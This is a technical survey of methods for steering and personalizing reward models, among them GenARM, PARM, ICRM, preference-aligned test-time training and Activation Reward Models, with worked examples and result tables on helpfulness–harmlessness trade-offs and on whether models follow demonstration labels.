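An ordinary reward model scores only complete answers. GenARM's reward models are themselves small language models that assign a probability to every possible next token, and an answer's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on these sums. At each token, GenARM then combines the reward models with the larger model, whose weights stay frozen:

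P(token) ∝ P_base(token) × P_help(token)^(α₁/β) × P_safe(token)^(α₂/β)

Here α₁ and α₂ are the user's weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a smaller β makes both reward models more influential.

Suppose β is 1 and an answer can begin with either "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6, the helpfulness model gives it 0.8 and the harmlessness model gives it 0.1. These probabilities correspond to odds of 1.5, 4 and 1/9, so the combined odds of "Sure" are 1.5 × 4^α₁ × (1/9)^α₂.

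| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 29% |
| 0 | 1 | 14% |

Each step down the table divides the odds by about 2.4. The user can change the balance at any time without retraining. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GenARM performed about as well as reinforcement learning rerun for each choice of weights. In the same tests, 7-billion-parameter reward models could guide a 65-billion-parameter base model.

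However, equal weights don't necessarily give the two objectives equal importance, because the weights have no natural scale. In these tests, the weight on helpfulness ranged from 0 to 1, while the weight on harmlessness ranged from 5 to 0.

### Later methods

GenARM has to run every reward model at every token, and reward models that were trained separately may not combine well. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with one reward model that takes the objectives' weights as an input. Each training step draws random weights and applies them to the objectives' losses, so the model is trained on many trade-offs.

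When a user asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, PARM listed methods when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when it was all on harmlessness. With equal weights, its response was a strange compromise that offered ways to reduce the risk of getting caught, then recommended accurate claims and legal advice.

Lin and colleagues measured a hypervolume of 113.38 for PARM and 99.34 for GenARM, which exceed 1 because the axes are reward scores instead of accuracies. They also calculated the mean inner product by multiplying each objective's weight by its reward, adding the products and averaging the totals over all the weightings. This measure is higher when the objectives with more weight receive more reward, and it rose from 0.80 with GenARM to 2.59 with PARM. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) then improved on PARM's hypervolume by 18.5% on a safety task.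 Its model encodes a written description of each objective and mixes the encodings according to the weights, but it still needs a list of objectives before training.

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains the chatbot itself to follow target scores. Reward models score the answers in the training data, and the scores go into the prompts, so the chatbot learns what an answer with, say, high helpfulness and moderate harmlessness looks like. After training, a formula converts the user's weights into target scores. With two objectives weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the first gets the highest possible target and the second gets one 60% of the way up its range. The method took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning with several objectives. The prompt gives preferences only as numbers, without examples for in-context learning, despite the method's name.

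*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the objectives as players in a game. At each token, every player offers the language model an incentive for each candidate token, up to the player's reward for that token multiplied by the user's weight for that objective. The language model shifts probability toward tokens with larger total incentives, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. A player gains when the language model chooses tokens that have a high reward for that player, but the incentives it offers are subtracted from its gain. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the offers until no player can do better by changing only its own.

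This method, CAGE, reached a hypervolume of 261.26, compared with 110.66 for GenARM and 102.64 for PARM. But Chen and colleagues used the same two reward models to assign rewards and to grade the results, which could favour a method that follows those rewards closely. With three objectives, the gain over GenARM was much smaller, with CAGE reaching 7.26 and GenARM 7.17.

GenARM also outperformed PARM here. Lin and colleagues found the opposite with the same 7-billion-parameter base model and prompts from the same dataset. The ranking seems to depend on details such as the length limit for answers and which weights are tested.

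### Weights compared with demonstrations

Weights give precise control. A developer can raise the weight on harmlessness from 0.5 to 0.6, observe the effect, and restore the old setting exactly. Demonstrations are harder to adjust because the scores also depend on which examples the developer picks.

But weights can only adjust objectives that someone has already named and collected training data for. Hong and colleagues argue that people's preferences often mix many qualities that are hard to list in advance, and that examples can convey such a mixture without anyone having to name its parts.

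There are also preferences that no weighting can express, even when the objectives are the right ones. Suppose that three answers have the following ratings out of 10:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

If the weight on helpfulness is w and the weight on harmlessness is 1 − w, A scores 1 + 9w, B scores 10 − 9w and C scores 5. Either A or B always scores at least 5.5, so C never ranks first. A user who prefers the compromise could instead supply two demonstrations, one in which an answer like C beats an answer like A and one in which it beats an answer like B. Hong and colleagues tested ICRM only on mixtures of two known objectives, so it is unclear whether it would learn from these demonstrations to favor compromises like C.

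### Mixed demonstrations in ICRM

Hong and colleagues took their examples from the two subsets of RM-Bench's Safety domain. The should-respond subset has 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The chosen answer is helpful and the rejected one is a refusal. The should-refuse subset has 284 harmful prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and the chosen answer is a refusal.

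The researchers gave ICRM five mixtures of demonstrations, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% from the should-respond subset and the rest from should-refuse. They measured accuracy on both subsets for each mixture and plotted the result as one point on the graph. As the share of should-respond demonstrations grew, accuracy rose on should-respond and fell on should-refuse. The points formed a fairly smooth curve, so ICRM shifted gradually from one behaviour to the other.

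The Llama-3.2-3B version covered a wide range of trade-offs. The Qwen3-4B version reached high accuracy on both subsets in some settings, and its hypervolume was higher for every number of demonstrations. Hypervolume grew with more demonstrations for both backbones. The main reported gain was 4%. In a separate comparison of training losses, the Qwen version's hypervolume rose from 0.94 with four demonstrations to 0.98 with 16 and 0.99 with 32.

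### A trade-off or two rules?

The two subsets contain different prompts, and no pair in either requires a choice between helpfulness and safety, despite the apparent trade-off in these results. A reward model that prefers helpful answers when the question is harmless and refusals when it is harmful would be right on every pair in both subsets.

The hypervolume of 0.99 shows that the two objectives conflict very little. If no mixture had been more than 90% accurate on both subsets, the square from 0.9 to 1 on each axis would have been outside the frontier, limiting the hypervolume to 0.99. Allowing for rounding, at least one mixture must have been about 88% accurate or better on both. ICRM had therefore mostly learned two compatible rules for two kinds of prompt.

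A static model can do nearly as well. The static Bradley–Terry model from the earlier RM-Bench comparison scored 96.0% on Safety. Plotted as a single point, it would give a hypervolume of roughly 0.89 to 0.94, depending on how its errors were divided between the subsets.

The smooth curve may instead show how ICRM generalizes from incomplete evidence. If every demonstration pairs a harmless question with a helpful answer, the user might want help with everything or only with harmless questions. With these demonstrations, ICRM became less accurate on harmful prompts, so ICRM moved at least partly toward the broader rule. For most developers this would be a mistake, and they could fix it by adding a few examples of refusals.

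Testing a real trade-off requires pairs on which the two objectives conflict. With PKU-SafeRLHF, a researcher can label some demonstrations by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness, then test on pairs where the two labels disagree. Hong and colleagues measured hypervolume for helpfulness and safety on PKU-SafeRLHF, and it was far lower than on RM-Bench, at 0.40 for the full method with 32 demonstrations.

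Whether ICRM's 0.40 is a good score depends on how many of the test pairs conflict. If all of them conflict, the two accuracies add up to 100%. A static model could then reach at most 0.25 and a model with five settings at most about 0.42, so ICRM would be close to the limit. If only half of them conflict, 0.40 would be poor, because a static model could reach 0.56 by getting all the non-conflicting pairs right and matching each objective's preference on half of the conflicting ones.

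### What the KL penalty contributes

Hong and colleagues also measured hypervolume for the four versions in their calibration comparison, to find out which part of ICRM makes it steerable. All four used Qwen3-4B and were trained with demonstrations. The fixed KL penalty had a weight of 0.1. The table shows the results for 4, 16 and 32 demonstrations.

| Training loss | PKU-SafeRLHF, 4 | 16 | 32 | RM-Bench, 4 | 16 | 32 |
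|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ICRM without KL | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| ICRM, fixed KL | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ICRM, weighted KL | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The calibration and root-mean-square errors on PKU-SafeRLHF followed a similar pattern. With 32 demonstrations, the root-mean-square error was 0.29 for Bradley–Terry, 0.29 without KL, 0.16 with fixed KL and 0.14 with weighted KL.

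Most of the improvement came from adding a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the Beta output, whose mean is the Bradley–Terry probability, made no consistent difference, and with four demonstrations it did worse than Bradley–Terry on every measure.

The penalty may help by limiting the score difference on each training pair, since a few demonstrations may not be enough to reverse a very large difference. Label smoothing would also limit the difference and is much simpler, so testing a Bradley–Terry model with label smoothing would show whether ICRM needs a Beta distribution.

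The evidence for making the penalty depend on the number of demonstrations is weaker. The weighted version was best with 32 demonstrations, about equal to the fixed version with 16, and no better with four. With λ = 0.1, the weighted penalty averages about 0.04 if the five context sizes used in training are equally common, compared with 0.1 for the fixed one, so a fixed penalty of 0.04 might have done just as well. Some of the differences in performance are only 0.01 or 0.02, and Hong and colleagues give no standard deviations for them.

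All four versions were trained with demonstrations, so the comparison cannot measure how much that training contributed. The training does seem necessary, since static models became less accurate when given demonstrations. But it was not enough to produce proportional steering, since the Bradley–Terry version's calibration error stayed about as high as that of random guessing.

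## Whether reward models read the preference labels

Training a reward model with demonstrations does not guarantee that it will use their labels. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the demonstrations given to personalized reward models, so that the opposite prediction became correct. The models changed only 14.05% of the predictions they had initially got right. These models were small, and ICRM does far better when its labels are reversed, so not all reward models fail this way. But neither study isolates the cause. Wang and colleagues address the problem by building the labels into an update of the model's weights, which makes them much harder for the model to ignore.

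### The flip test

The reward models in this test were ordinary classifiers whose input contained four demonstrations from one user, followed by a prompt and an answer to score. Their backbones were Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues trained and tested them on three datasets of simulated users:

- UF-P-2 has two types of user from UltraFeedback, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty.
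- UF-P-4 adds users who value instruction following and users who value truthfulness.
- PersonalLLM gives each user a different weighted mix of ten existing reward models.

The flip test compares a model's predictions for one target pair before and after swapping some of the labels in the demonstrations, with all prompts and answers unchanged.

Flipping labels does not always change the correct prediction. If the researchers flip one label out of four, the new set may match no user in the dataset, or it may match a user who prefers the same answer as the original user. The researchers therefore checked every altered set against the rules that had generated the data. They kept a set only if at least one simulated user could have produced it and every such user would prefer the other answer in the target pair.

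The flip rate is the share of valid altered sets that changed the model's prediction for a target pair, averaged over the pairs that the model initially got right. It is 100% for a model that always follows the labels and 0% for one that ignores them.

### Why low accuracy is not enough

On UF-P-2, the models with demonstrations in their input were 53.33% accurate with the Qwen backbone and 51.88% with the Llama backbone, barely better than guessing. They may have ignored the labels, but the low accuracy could have other causes.

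Suppose a model always infers correctly whether a user values honesty or helpfulness, but identifies the more honest of two new answers only 55% of the time. It will be about 55% accurate for both types of user. But if every label in the demonstrations is reversed, it will switch to the other answer every time, so its flip rate is 100%. This model needs to get better at judging answers, whereas a model with a flip rate near zero needs to connect the labels to the answers.

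A low flip rate, on the other hand, does imply low accuracy when the users always disagree. Imagine testing each target pair twice, with every label reversed the second time. If a model has accuracy A in both rounds and flip rate f, it is right both times on a share fA of the pairs and right exactly once on a share 2A(1 − f). These shares cannot add up to more than 1, so

A ≤ 1/(2 − f)

With a flip rate of 14%, accuracy can be at most 54%.

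When users agree on some pairs, a reward model can achieve fairly good accuracy without adapting to each user. On UF-P-4, a static Qwen model scored 58.35% and the version with demonstrations scored 60.46%. Most of the second model's accuracy above chance therefore reflects preferences that the users share.

### Better training accuracy without the labels

Wang and colleagues used accuracy on the training data to rule out the simplest explanation for a low flip rate, that the models ignored the demonstrations completely. On UF-P-2, demonstrations raised the Qwen model's training accuracy from 48.44% to 97.06% and the Llama model's from 49.55% to 99.81%. Training accuracy also rose substantially on the other two datasets.

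The demonstrations therefore contained something that helped the models predict the training labels but was almost useless for new prompts. The researchers suspect the models used a shortcut, such as relying on which questions the user had answered before.

A reward model could fit its training data without using the labels that show which answers the user chose in the demonstrations. Suppose the training data contains the same pair of answers about tides twice, once for each type of user, with opposite labels. Without demonstrations the two copies are identical, so no model can get both right, which fits the training accuracy of about 50%. With demonstrations, the two copies almost certainly come with different questions, because the researchers drew the four demonstrations for each example from a pool of 100 pairs, which allows 3,921,225 combinations. A model could then memorize that answer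 A wins when the earlier questions are about eggs, leaves, visas and chess, and that B wins when they are about rent, soup, taxes and volcanoes. It would have nothing memorized for a new prompt, so it would have to guess.

A modified training set could test this. If both users had the same four questions in their demonstrations, only the labels would distinguish the two copies, and a model would have to use them to do better than 50% in training. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* gives some reason to think changing the training data would help, since training with arbitrary symbols as labels made models better at following flipped labels.

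Wang and colleagues tried a simpler fix. In both training and testing, they instructed the Qwen model before the demonstrations to pay attention to the labels, compare the chosen and rejected answers, and work out what the user likes.

| Dataset | Measure | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | Flip rate | 6.83% | 8.98% |
| UF-P-2 | Test accuracy | 53.33% | 53.97% |
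| UF-P-4 | Flip rate | 20.82% | 8.17% |
| UF-P-4 | Test accuracy | 60.46% | 58.80% |

The instruction improved results slightly on one dataset and worsened them by more on the other. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the instruction did not make the shortcut less rewarding in training.

### Why did ICRM do better?

ICRM also takes its demonstrations as text, but it followed reversed labels on up to 89% of test pairs. This figure is an accuracy rather than a flip rate, so the two results are not directly comparable. But ICRM's accuracies set a minimum for its flip rate.

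In the February 2026 version of their paper, Hong and colleagues report results on SafeRLHF with four demonstrations, the same number as in the flip test. ICRM was 87.8% accurate with the original labels and 85.8% accurate with reversed ones. It must therefore have been right both times on at least 73.6% of pairs, which means it changed at least 84% of its initially correct predictions, compared with 14% for the other models. Neither the choice of measure nor the number of demonstrations can explain a gap that large.

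Several other differences might.

| | Models in the flip test | ICRM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.5 or 1 billion | 3 or 4 billion |
| Backbone | Instruction-tuned | Trained only to continue text |
| Training examples | 7,516 to 15,740 | About 65,000 |
| Source of demonstrations | A fixed pool of 100 pairs | The whole training set |
| Training loss | Bradley–Terry | Beta distribution with a KL penalty |
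| Standards in the test | Helpfulness, honesty and similar qualities | Safety or its opposite |

Safety is an easier test standard than honesty. A refusal to explain bomb-making looks nothing like a set of instructions, and ICRM had already learned from its training data which is safer. Two ordinary chatbot answers may differ only slightly in honesty, so the better one can be harder to identify.

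The training loss could matter too. The Bradley–Terry version of ICRM has a calibration error about as high as random guessing's, which could be a more severe form of the same failure. But a model that reversed its choices only once at least 70% of the demonstrations had flipped labels would also have an error of about 0.25, and it would pass a flip test that reversed every label. Running the flip test on the Bradley–Terry version would distinguish between these two explanations.

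### Earlier evidence about labels

Researchers had already argued over whether language models use the labels in their examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones. They tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Performance generally fell by no more than 5 points. The examples still helped because they showed the model the format, the kind of text to expect and the possible labels.

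One of the 12 models, MetaICL, was trained with examples in its input, much like the reward models in the flip test. Random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suggested that this kind of training encourages a model to rely on whatever is easiest to use, such as the format, and to neglect the link between inputs and labels.

Random labels are a fairly weak test, though. In a task with two labels, about half of them are still correct, and the wrong ones follow no pattern that a model could learn. The model can also rely on its earlier training, which is enough to classify a glowing film review as positive without any examples.

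Reversing every label gave different results. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipping all the labels in the prompt lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, measured against the original labels, so the model mostly followed the flipped examples. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* matched flipped labels only about half the time. But it was about 93% accurate with correct labels, so the reversal must have changed roughly half of its correct predictions.

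These results suggest that small size and instruction tuning both put the models in the flip test at a disadvantage, but *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) complicates that explanation. It traces how a language model connects examples to arbitrary labels. Attention heads in the middle layers store the class of each example at the position of its label, and the model can then retrieve the label whose stored class matches the new input. The same kinds of components appear in models of one family from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and they still work after instruction tuning. However, the larger models are better at following flipped labels that contradict the usual meaning of the words.

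A model with 0.5 billion parameters may therefore be able, in principle, to match labels to examples. But preference demonstrations are harder because each label applies to an answer that may be several paragraphs long, and the model has to compare two such answers. Wang and colleagues also suspect that models lose track of which label belongs to which answer when demonstrations are long.

Training may matter as much as size. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* used a dataset in which any candidate answer could be right, depending on the user's earlier feedback. Language models without special training struggled to use the feedback, both when acting as reward models and when writing answers. Fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better.

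Another test, which swaps users, suggests that weak personalization is not limited to the smallest models or to text demonstrations. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) gave personalized reward models the examples or learned parameters of the wrong user. This changed how closely the selected answers matched the right user's own writing by at most 0.0008 in ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The result is harder to interpret than that of the flip test, because two users may have similar tastes and the candidate answers may be much alike.

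The experiments clearly rule out only one explanation for the 14% flip rate, that the models did not use the demonstrations at all. They also show that a clearer instruction does not reliably fix the problem. The models in the flip test differ from ICRM in size, instruction tuning, training data and loss, and separating the effects of these differences would require training models that differ in only one of them at a time.

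### Writing the labels into the weights

Wang and colleagues propose preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), which uses each demonstration to make a small change to some of the reward model's weights. These weights, called fast weights, return to their original values before the model adapts to another user. The method does not depend on the model learning what the words "chosen" and "rejected" mean.

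Each layer of a transformer includes a small feed-forward network. Its last step multiplies a list of numbers, k, by a matrix of weights, W. P-TTT uses this matrix as the fast weights in one layer out of every six. Adapting to a user works as follows:

1. The model processes the chosen and rejected answers separately, each with its prompt, and records k at the final token of each. These two lists are k⁺ and k⁻.
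2. It adds ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ to W, where η is a learning rate (0.5 in the experiments) and v is a fixed direction that the model calculates from the weights of its reward head.
3. It repeats this for every demonstration.
4. It scores new answers with the updated W, which it applies only at the final token of each answer. The demonstrations are no longer in the input.

The update is a gradient descent step on the objective −vᵀW(k⁺ − k⁻). Minimizing this objective moves the layer's output further along v for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. Because the objective is linear in W, its gradient is −v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ, and the model can make the update without backpropagation, the slow procedure that normally calculates gradients.

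Before deployment, the entire model is trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss on target pairs, scored with the updated weights. It can therefore learn to produce lists k and a direction v that make the updates useful.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that k contains only two numbers, the first high for short answers and the second high for detailed ones. Let v and the reward head's weights, v_r, both be (1, 0), and let η be 0.5. The user chooses a short answer with k⁺ = (1, 0) over a detailed one with k⁻ = (0, 1). The difference is (1, −1), so the update adds this matrix to W:

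| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 |

An answer's score changes by 0.5 times its first number minus 0.5 times its second. Of two new answers about tides, the short answer A has k = (0.8, 0.3) and the detailed answer B has k = (0.2, 0.9).

| Labels in the demonstration | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Change in A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
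| Original | +0.25 | −0.35 | +0.60 |
| Reversed | −0.25 | +0.35 | −0.60 |

The same thing happens with any number of demonstrations and dimensions. Write s for the sum of k⁺ − k⁻ over all the demonstrations, and M for the reward margin, which is A's score minus B's. The total change in the margin is

ΔM = η (v_r · v) (s · (k_A − k_B))

The model calculates each k from a prompt and an answer without using their label, so reversing every label turns s into −s and changes nothing else in the formula. The margin shift therefore changes sign but keeps its size. Wang and colleagues prove this as their first theorem.

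The theorem applies only to the shift, so reversing the labels doesn't always flip the final prediction. If A was 0.2 ahead before any demonstrations, its lead becomes 0.8 with the original labels and −0.4 with reversed ones, so the prediction flips. If A was 1.0 ahead, its lead becomes 1.6 or 0.4, and A wins either way. The proof also covers only a single layer whose output feeds directly into the score. The actual model has fast weights in several layers, with nonlinear steps between them, so the symmetry is only approximate.

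The theorem also does not guarantee that the shift goes in the right direction. A second theorem shows that an answer's score rises if it resembles a chosen answer from the demonstrations and falls if it resembles a rejected one. The proof assumes that v equals v_r and that the contributions of all the other answers in the demonstrations cancel exactly, which is unlikely in practice. They do not cancel in the example, where answer A resembles the chosen answer (0.8) but also slightly resembles the rejected one (0.3), and its score rises in proportion to the difference.

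The subtraction also makes the suspected shortcut harder to use. Both answers in a demonstration follow the same question, so any part of k that only identifies the question tends to cancel in k⁺ − k⁻. If two users have opposite preferences on the same questions, P-TTT has to shift its scores in opposite directions for them.

### Results

Wang and colleagues compared P-TTT with eight other methods, averaging accuracy over three training runs. Three of the eight, GPO, VPL and SPL (Kim and Kim's modification of VPL), compress the demonstrations with an encoder. PLUS, by Nam and colleagues, summarizes each user in words. MRM fine-tunes a small set of parameters for each user, and In-Place TTT updates fast weights to predict the next token instead of a preference.

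| Method | Qwen, UF-P-2 | Qwen, UF-P-4 | Qwen, PersonalLLM | Llama, UF-P-2 | Llama, UF-P-4 | Llama, PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static Bradley–Terry | 49.88 | 58.35 | 48.83 | 49.92 | 58.47 | 49.97 |
| Demonstrations as text | 53.33 | 60.46 | 51.05 | 51.88 | 60.08 | 56.02 |
| PLUS | 51.76 | 58.86 | 50.65 | 51.36 | 58.67 | 50.80 |
| GPO | 50.52 | 55.44 | 50.25 | 50.76 | 56.57 | 50.10 |
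| VPL | 50.16 | 57.73 | 50.07 | 50.24 | 58.57 | 50.02 |
| SPL | 52.68 | 58.80 | 50.18 | 50.60 | 59.20 | 50.13 |
| MRM | 69.55 | 59.40 | 58.23 | 70.71 | 62.29 | 57.40 |
| In-Place TTT | 50.32 | 52.73 | 50.07 | 50.28 | 52.77 | 49.52 |
| P-TTT | 75.40 | 64.00 | 61.27 | 74.48 | 64.60 | 62.50 |

P-TTT was the most accurate method in every column, beating the next best, usually MRM, by 2.3 to 5.9 points. Its lead over demonstrations as text was largest on UF-P-2, at about 22 points for both backbones.

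The result on UF-P-2 also helps explain the original failure. P-TTT reached about 75% accuracy with the same small backbones, the same training data and four demonstrations, so small models can evidently tell helpful answers from honest ones well enough to do much better than 53%. The text-based models' main difficulty was using the labels.

P-TTT's average flip rate was 77.81%, a large improvement on 14.05%. The improvement partly results from the design, because reversing all the labels has to push the margin the other way. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence that the updates capture what users want.

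P-TTT's accuracy is further evidence that compression didn't hold the encoder methods back. P-TTT also compresses what it stores about a user, using a single vector s in each layer regardless of the number of demonstrations. But the labels determine the sign of s by construction, while an encoder has to learn what the labels mean.

### Ablations and speed

Wang and colleagues removed P-TTT's two main components one at a time, using the Qwen backbone. One version updated and applied the fast weights at every token instead of only at the end of each answer. The other kept the end-of-answer updates but replaced the preference objective with In-Place TTT's next-token objective.

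| Version | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full P-TTT | 75.40 | 64.00 | 61.27 |
| Updates at every token | 59.50 | 50.24 | 53.65 |
| Next-token objective | 50.12 | 58.19 | about 50 |
| Full P-TTT with demonstrations kept in the input | 75.84 | 64.06 | 61.10 |

With the next-token objective, accuracy fell to about that of a static model, so changing weights at test time is not enough by itself to improve accuracy. Updating at every token was even worse on UF-P-4, where the model scored 8 points below a static one. An answer's early tokens come before most of what the user was judging, which may be why updates based on them add so much noise.

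Keeping the demonstrations in the input made almost no difference. Either the fast weights already held whatever the model could use from them, or the model was no better than before at using demonstrations as text.

Leaving the demonstrations out of the input saves time. P-TTT scored a batch of 32 samples in 2.4 to 4.7 seconds, 1.70 to 1.83 times faster than putting the demonstrations in the input and 6.21 to 9.72 times faster than fine-tuning the reward model on each user's demonstrations for three steps.

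### How far the results extend

All of these experiments used models with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how larger reward models use labels. P-TTT might offer less of an advantage over a 4-billion-parameter model that already follows the labels, as ICRM does. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same data.

The users were simulated and completely consistent. On UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, the test users also belonged to the same types as the training users. PersonalLLM is a better test of adaptation, because half of its 2,000 test samples came from 20 users who were not in the training data. But Wang and colleagues report only the combined accuracy for new and familiar users, so P-TTT might have done worse on the new ones.

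The test demonstrations also came from the same pool of 100 pairs used for demonstrations in training. On UF-P-2, each pair would have served as a demonstration about 300 times during one pass through the training data. P-TTT's results, like VPL's, may therefore depend on reusing questions from training.

P-TTT's behaviour with more examples is also uncertain. It sums its updates instead of averaging them, so 64 similar demonstrations would shift the scores about 16 times as far as the four used in these experiments. Without a lower learning rate, a user's past choices could outweigh everything the reward model had learned about good answers in general.

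## Other ways to use preference examples

ICRM and P-TTT both depend on a classifier that developers trained with demonstrations. Researchers have also used examples to infer a standard of judgment by copying a language model's internal activity, by adjusting a few numbers for each user, and by describing the user in words. These methods can do well on simulated users, but they usually improve predictions of real people's choices by only about one to eight percentage points. When someone can state the preference, a written rubric usually works at least as well.

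### Examples in a judge's prompt

The simplest approach is to put labelled examples in a generative judge's prompt. This requires no training, but the judge may not follow the examples.

The results are inconsistent. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) reports tests of two open 7-billion-parameter models that accept both images and text, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs about chat, safety and reasoning, eight examples raised Qwen's accuracy from 71.97% to 74.56% but lowered LLaVA's from 57.93% to 50.71%, about chance. LLaVA's largest fall was on ordinary chat questions, from 82.89% to 43.42%.

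The format of the examples may have contributed. In the published sample prompts, the instructions call for a short explanation before the verdict, but the worked examples contain only the verdict. A judge that copied them would skip its reasoning. In the ICRM experiments, the few-shot judge also followed mixed demonstrations less closely than ICRM did.

### Copying a model's activations

An Activation Reward Model uses the examples once and then leaves them out of the prompt. It works on attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The method has four steps:

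1. Turn each example into a question, such as whether an answer meets a certain criterion, and run the language model on it.
2. Record the output of every attention head at the last token of the question, and average each head's outputs over all the examples.
3. Select the heads that matter. An algorithm called REINFORCE tries random selections, checks how well the model judges labelled examples with the averages inserted at those heads, and makes successful selections more likely. This takes 600 optimization steps.
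4. Ask the same question about a new answer, replace the selected heads' outputs with their averages, and read the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes". That probability is the score.

The model's weights never change. The table shows overall accuracy on RewardBench.

| Method | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no examples | 57.93% | 71.97% |
| Judge, 8 examples | 50.71% | 74.56% |
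| Probability of "Yes", nothing inserted | 49.09% | 50.06% |
| Activation Reward Model | 68.84% | 77.24% |

Without the inserted averages, judging by the probability of "Yes" was no better than guessing. Inserting them raised Qwen's accuracy by 27 points, but Qwen could reach 72% without them when it gave its verdict in words, so most of the gain recovered an ability it already had. RewardBench also tests general quality, so a high score on it is weak evidence that the method can learn an unusual standard.

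The Activation Reward Model had far more examples than the judge, up to 130 from each part of the benchmark. It didn't need most of them, since it still scored 76.06% using Qwen with 12 examples. Fine-tuning Qwen on 130 examples instead gave 73.56%.

The researchers expect the method to work best for narrow, well-defined standards. They argue that a few examples can show what counts as unsafe, but a few math problems cannot represent all of mathematics. Their results on questions about images support this: LLaVA's accuracy on safety rose from 4.90% to 81.62%. On RewardBench, however, the gain over the judge without examples was about 2 points on safety for both models, compared with 16 and 8 points on reasoning.

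### Correcting a known bias

The same researchers built PreferenceHack to test whether a few examples can correct a reward model's bad habits. It has six parts, each with 80 labelled examples and 920 test pairs. Three parts contain only text:

- **Length:** a person's summary of a Reddit post against a long, repetitive one that GPT-4o-mini wrote.
- **Format:** a good chatbot reply against an unhelpful list.
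- **Positivity:** a useful answer against a flattering rewrite without the useful information.

The other three parts pair correct image captions with incorrect ones that have the same biases added. On the text parts, accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Length | Format | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge, no examples | 3.91% | 48.04% | 92.39% |
| LLaVA judge, no examples | 14.46% | 44.89% | 59.24% |
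| LLaVA judge, 8 examples | 23.15% | 37.50% | 57.17% |
| LLaVA Activation Reward Model | 49.24% | 79.89% | 90.11% |
| Qwen judge, no examples | 1.41% | 41.63% | 88.70% |
| Qwen judge, 8 examples | 8.70% | 47.39% | 87.28% |
| Qwen Activation Reward Model | 78.37% | 68.26% | 96.74% |

On length, Qwen as a judge chose the padded summary almost every time, and the inserted activations mostly reversed that preference. LLaVA improved a lot, but only to chance level.

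However, in the length part, the shorter summary is always the right answer, in both the examples and the test. A model could do well by learning to prefer shorter summaries, which would replace one bias with its opposite. Adding pairs in which the longer summary is better would show whether the model had learned to ignore length.

### A few numbers for each user

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) gives each user a tiny reward model of their own. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, define a user's score for an answer as a weighted sum of two base reward functions:

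r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y)

All users share φ₁ and φ₂, which take an existing reward model's embeddings as input. Only the two weights differ between users. To adapt to a new user, MRM starts from shared weights w₀ and takes one gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss for that user's comparisons.

Suppose φ₁ is higher for short answers, φ₂ is higher for detailed ones, and w₀ is (1, 1). The user chooses a short answer that is 0.8 higher on φ₁ and 0.6 lower on φ₂ than the rejected one. The margin is 0.2, so the model gave this choice a probability of 0.55. With a learning rate of 1, the step adds 0.45 × (0.8, −0.6) to the weights, which become (1.36, 0.73). In a new pair, the short answer is 0.5 higher on φ₁ and 0.6 lower on φ₂. Its margin moves from −0.10 to +0.24, so it now scores higher than the other answer. Reversing the example's label would move the weights in the opposite direction,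 so the labels affect the scores by construction, as they do in P-TTT.

Training prepares the model for this single step. For each training user, MRM adapts the weights on 10% of the user's comparisons and measures the loss on the other 90%. It then updates w₀, φ₁ and φ₂ to reduce that loss, with more emphasis on users whose choices remain hard to predict after adaptation.

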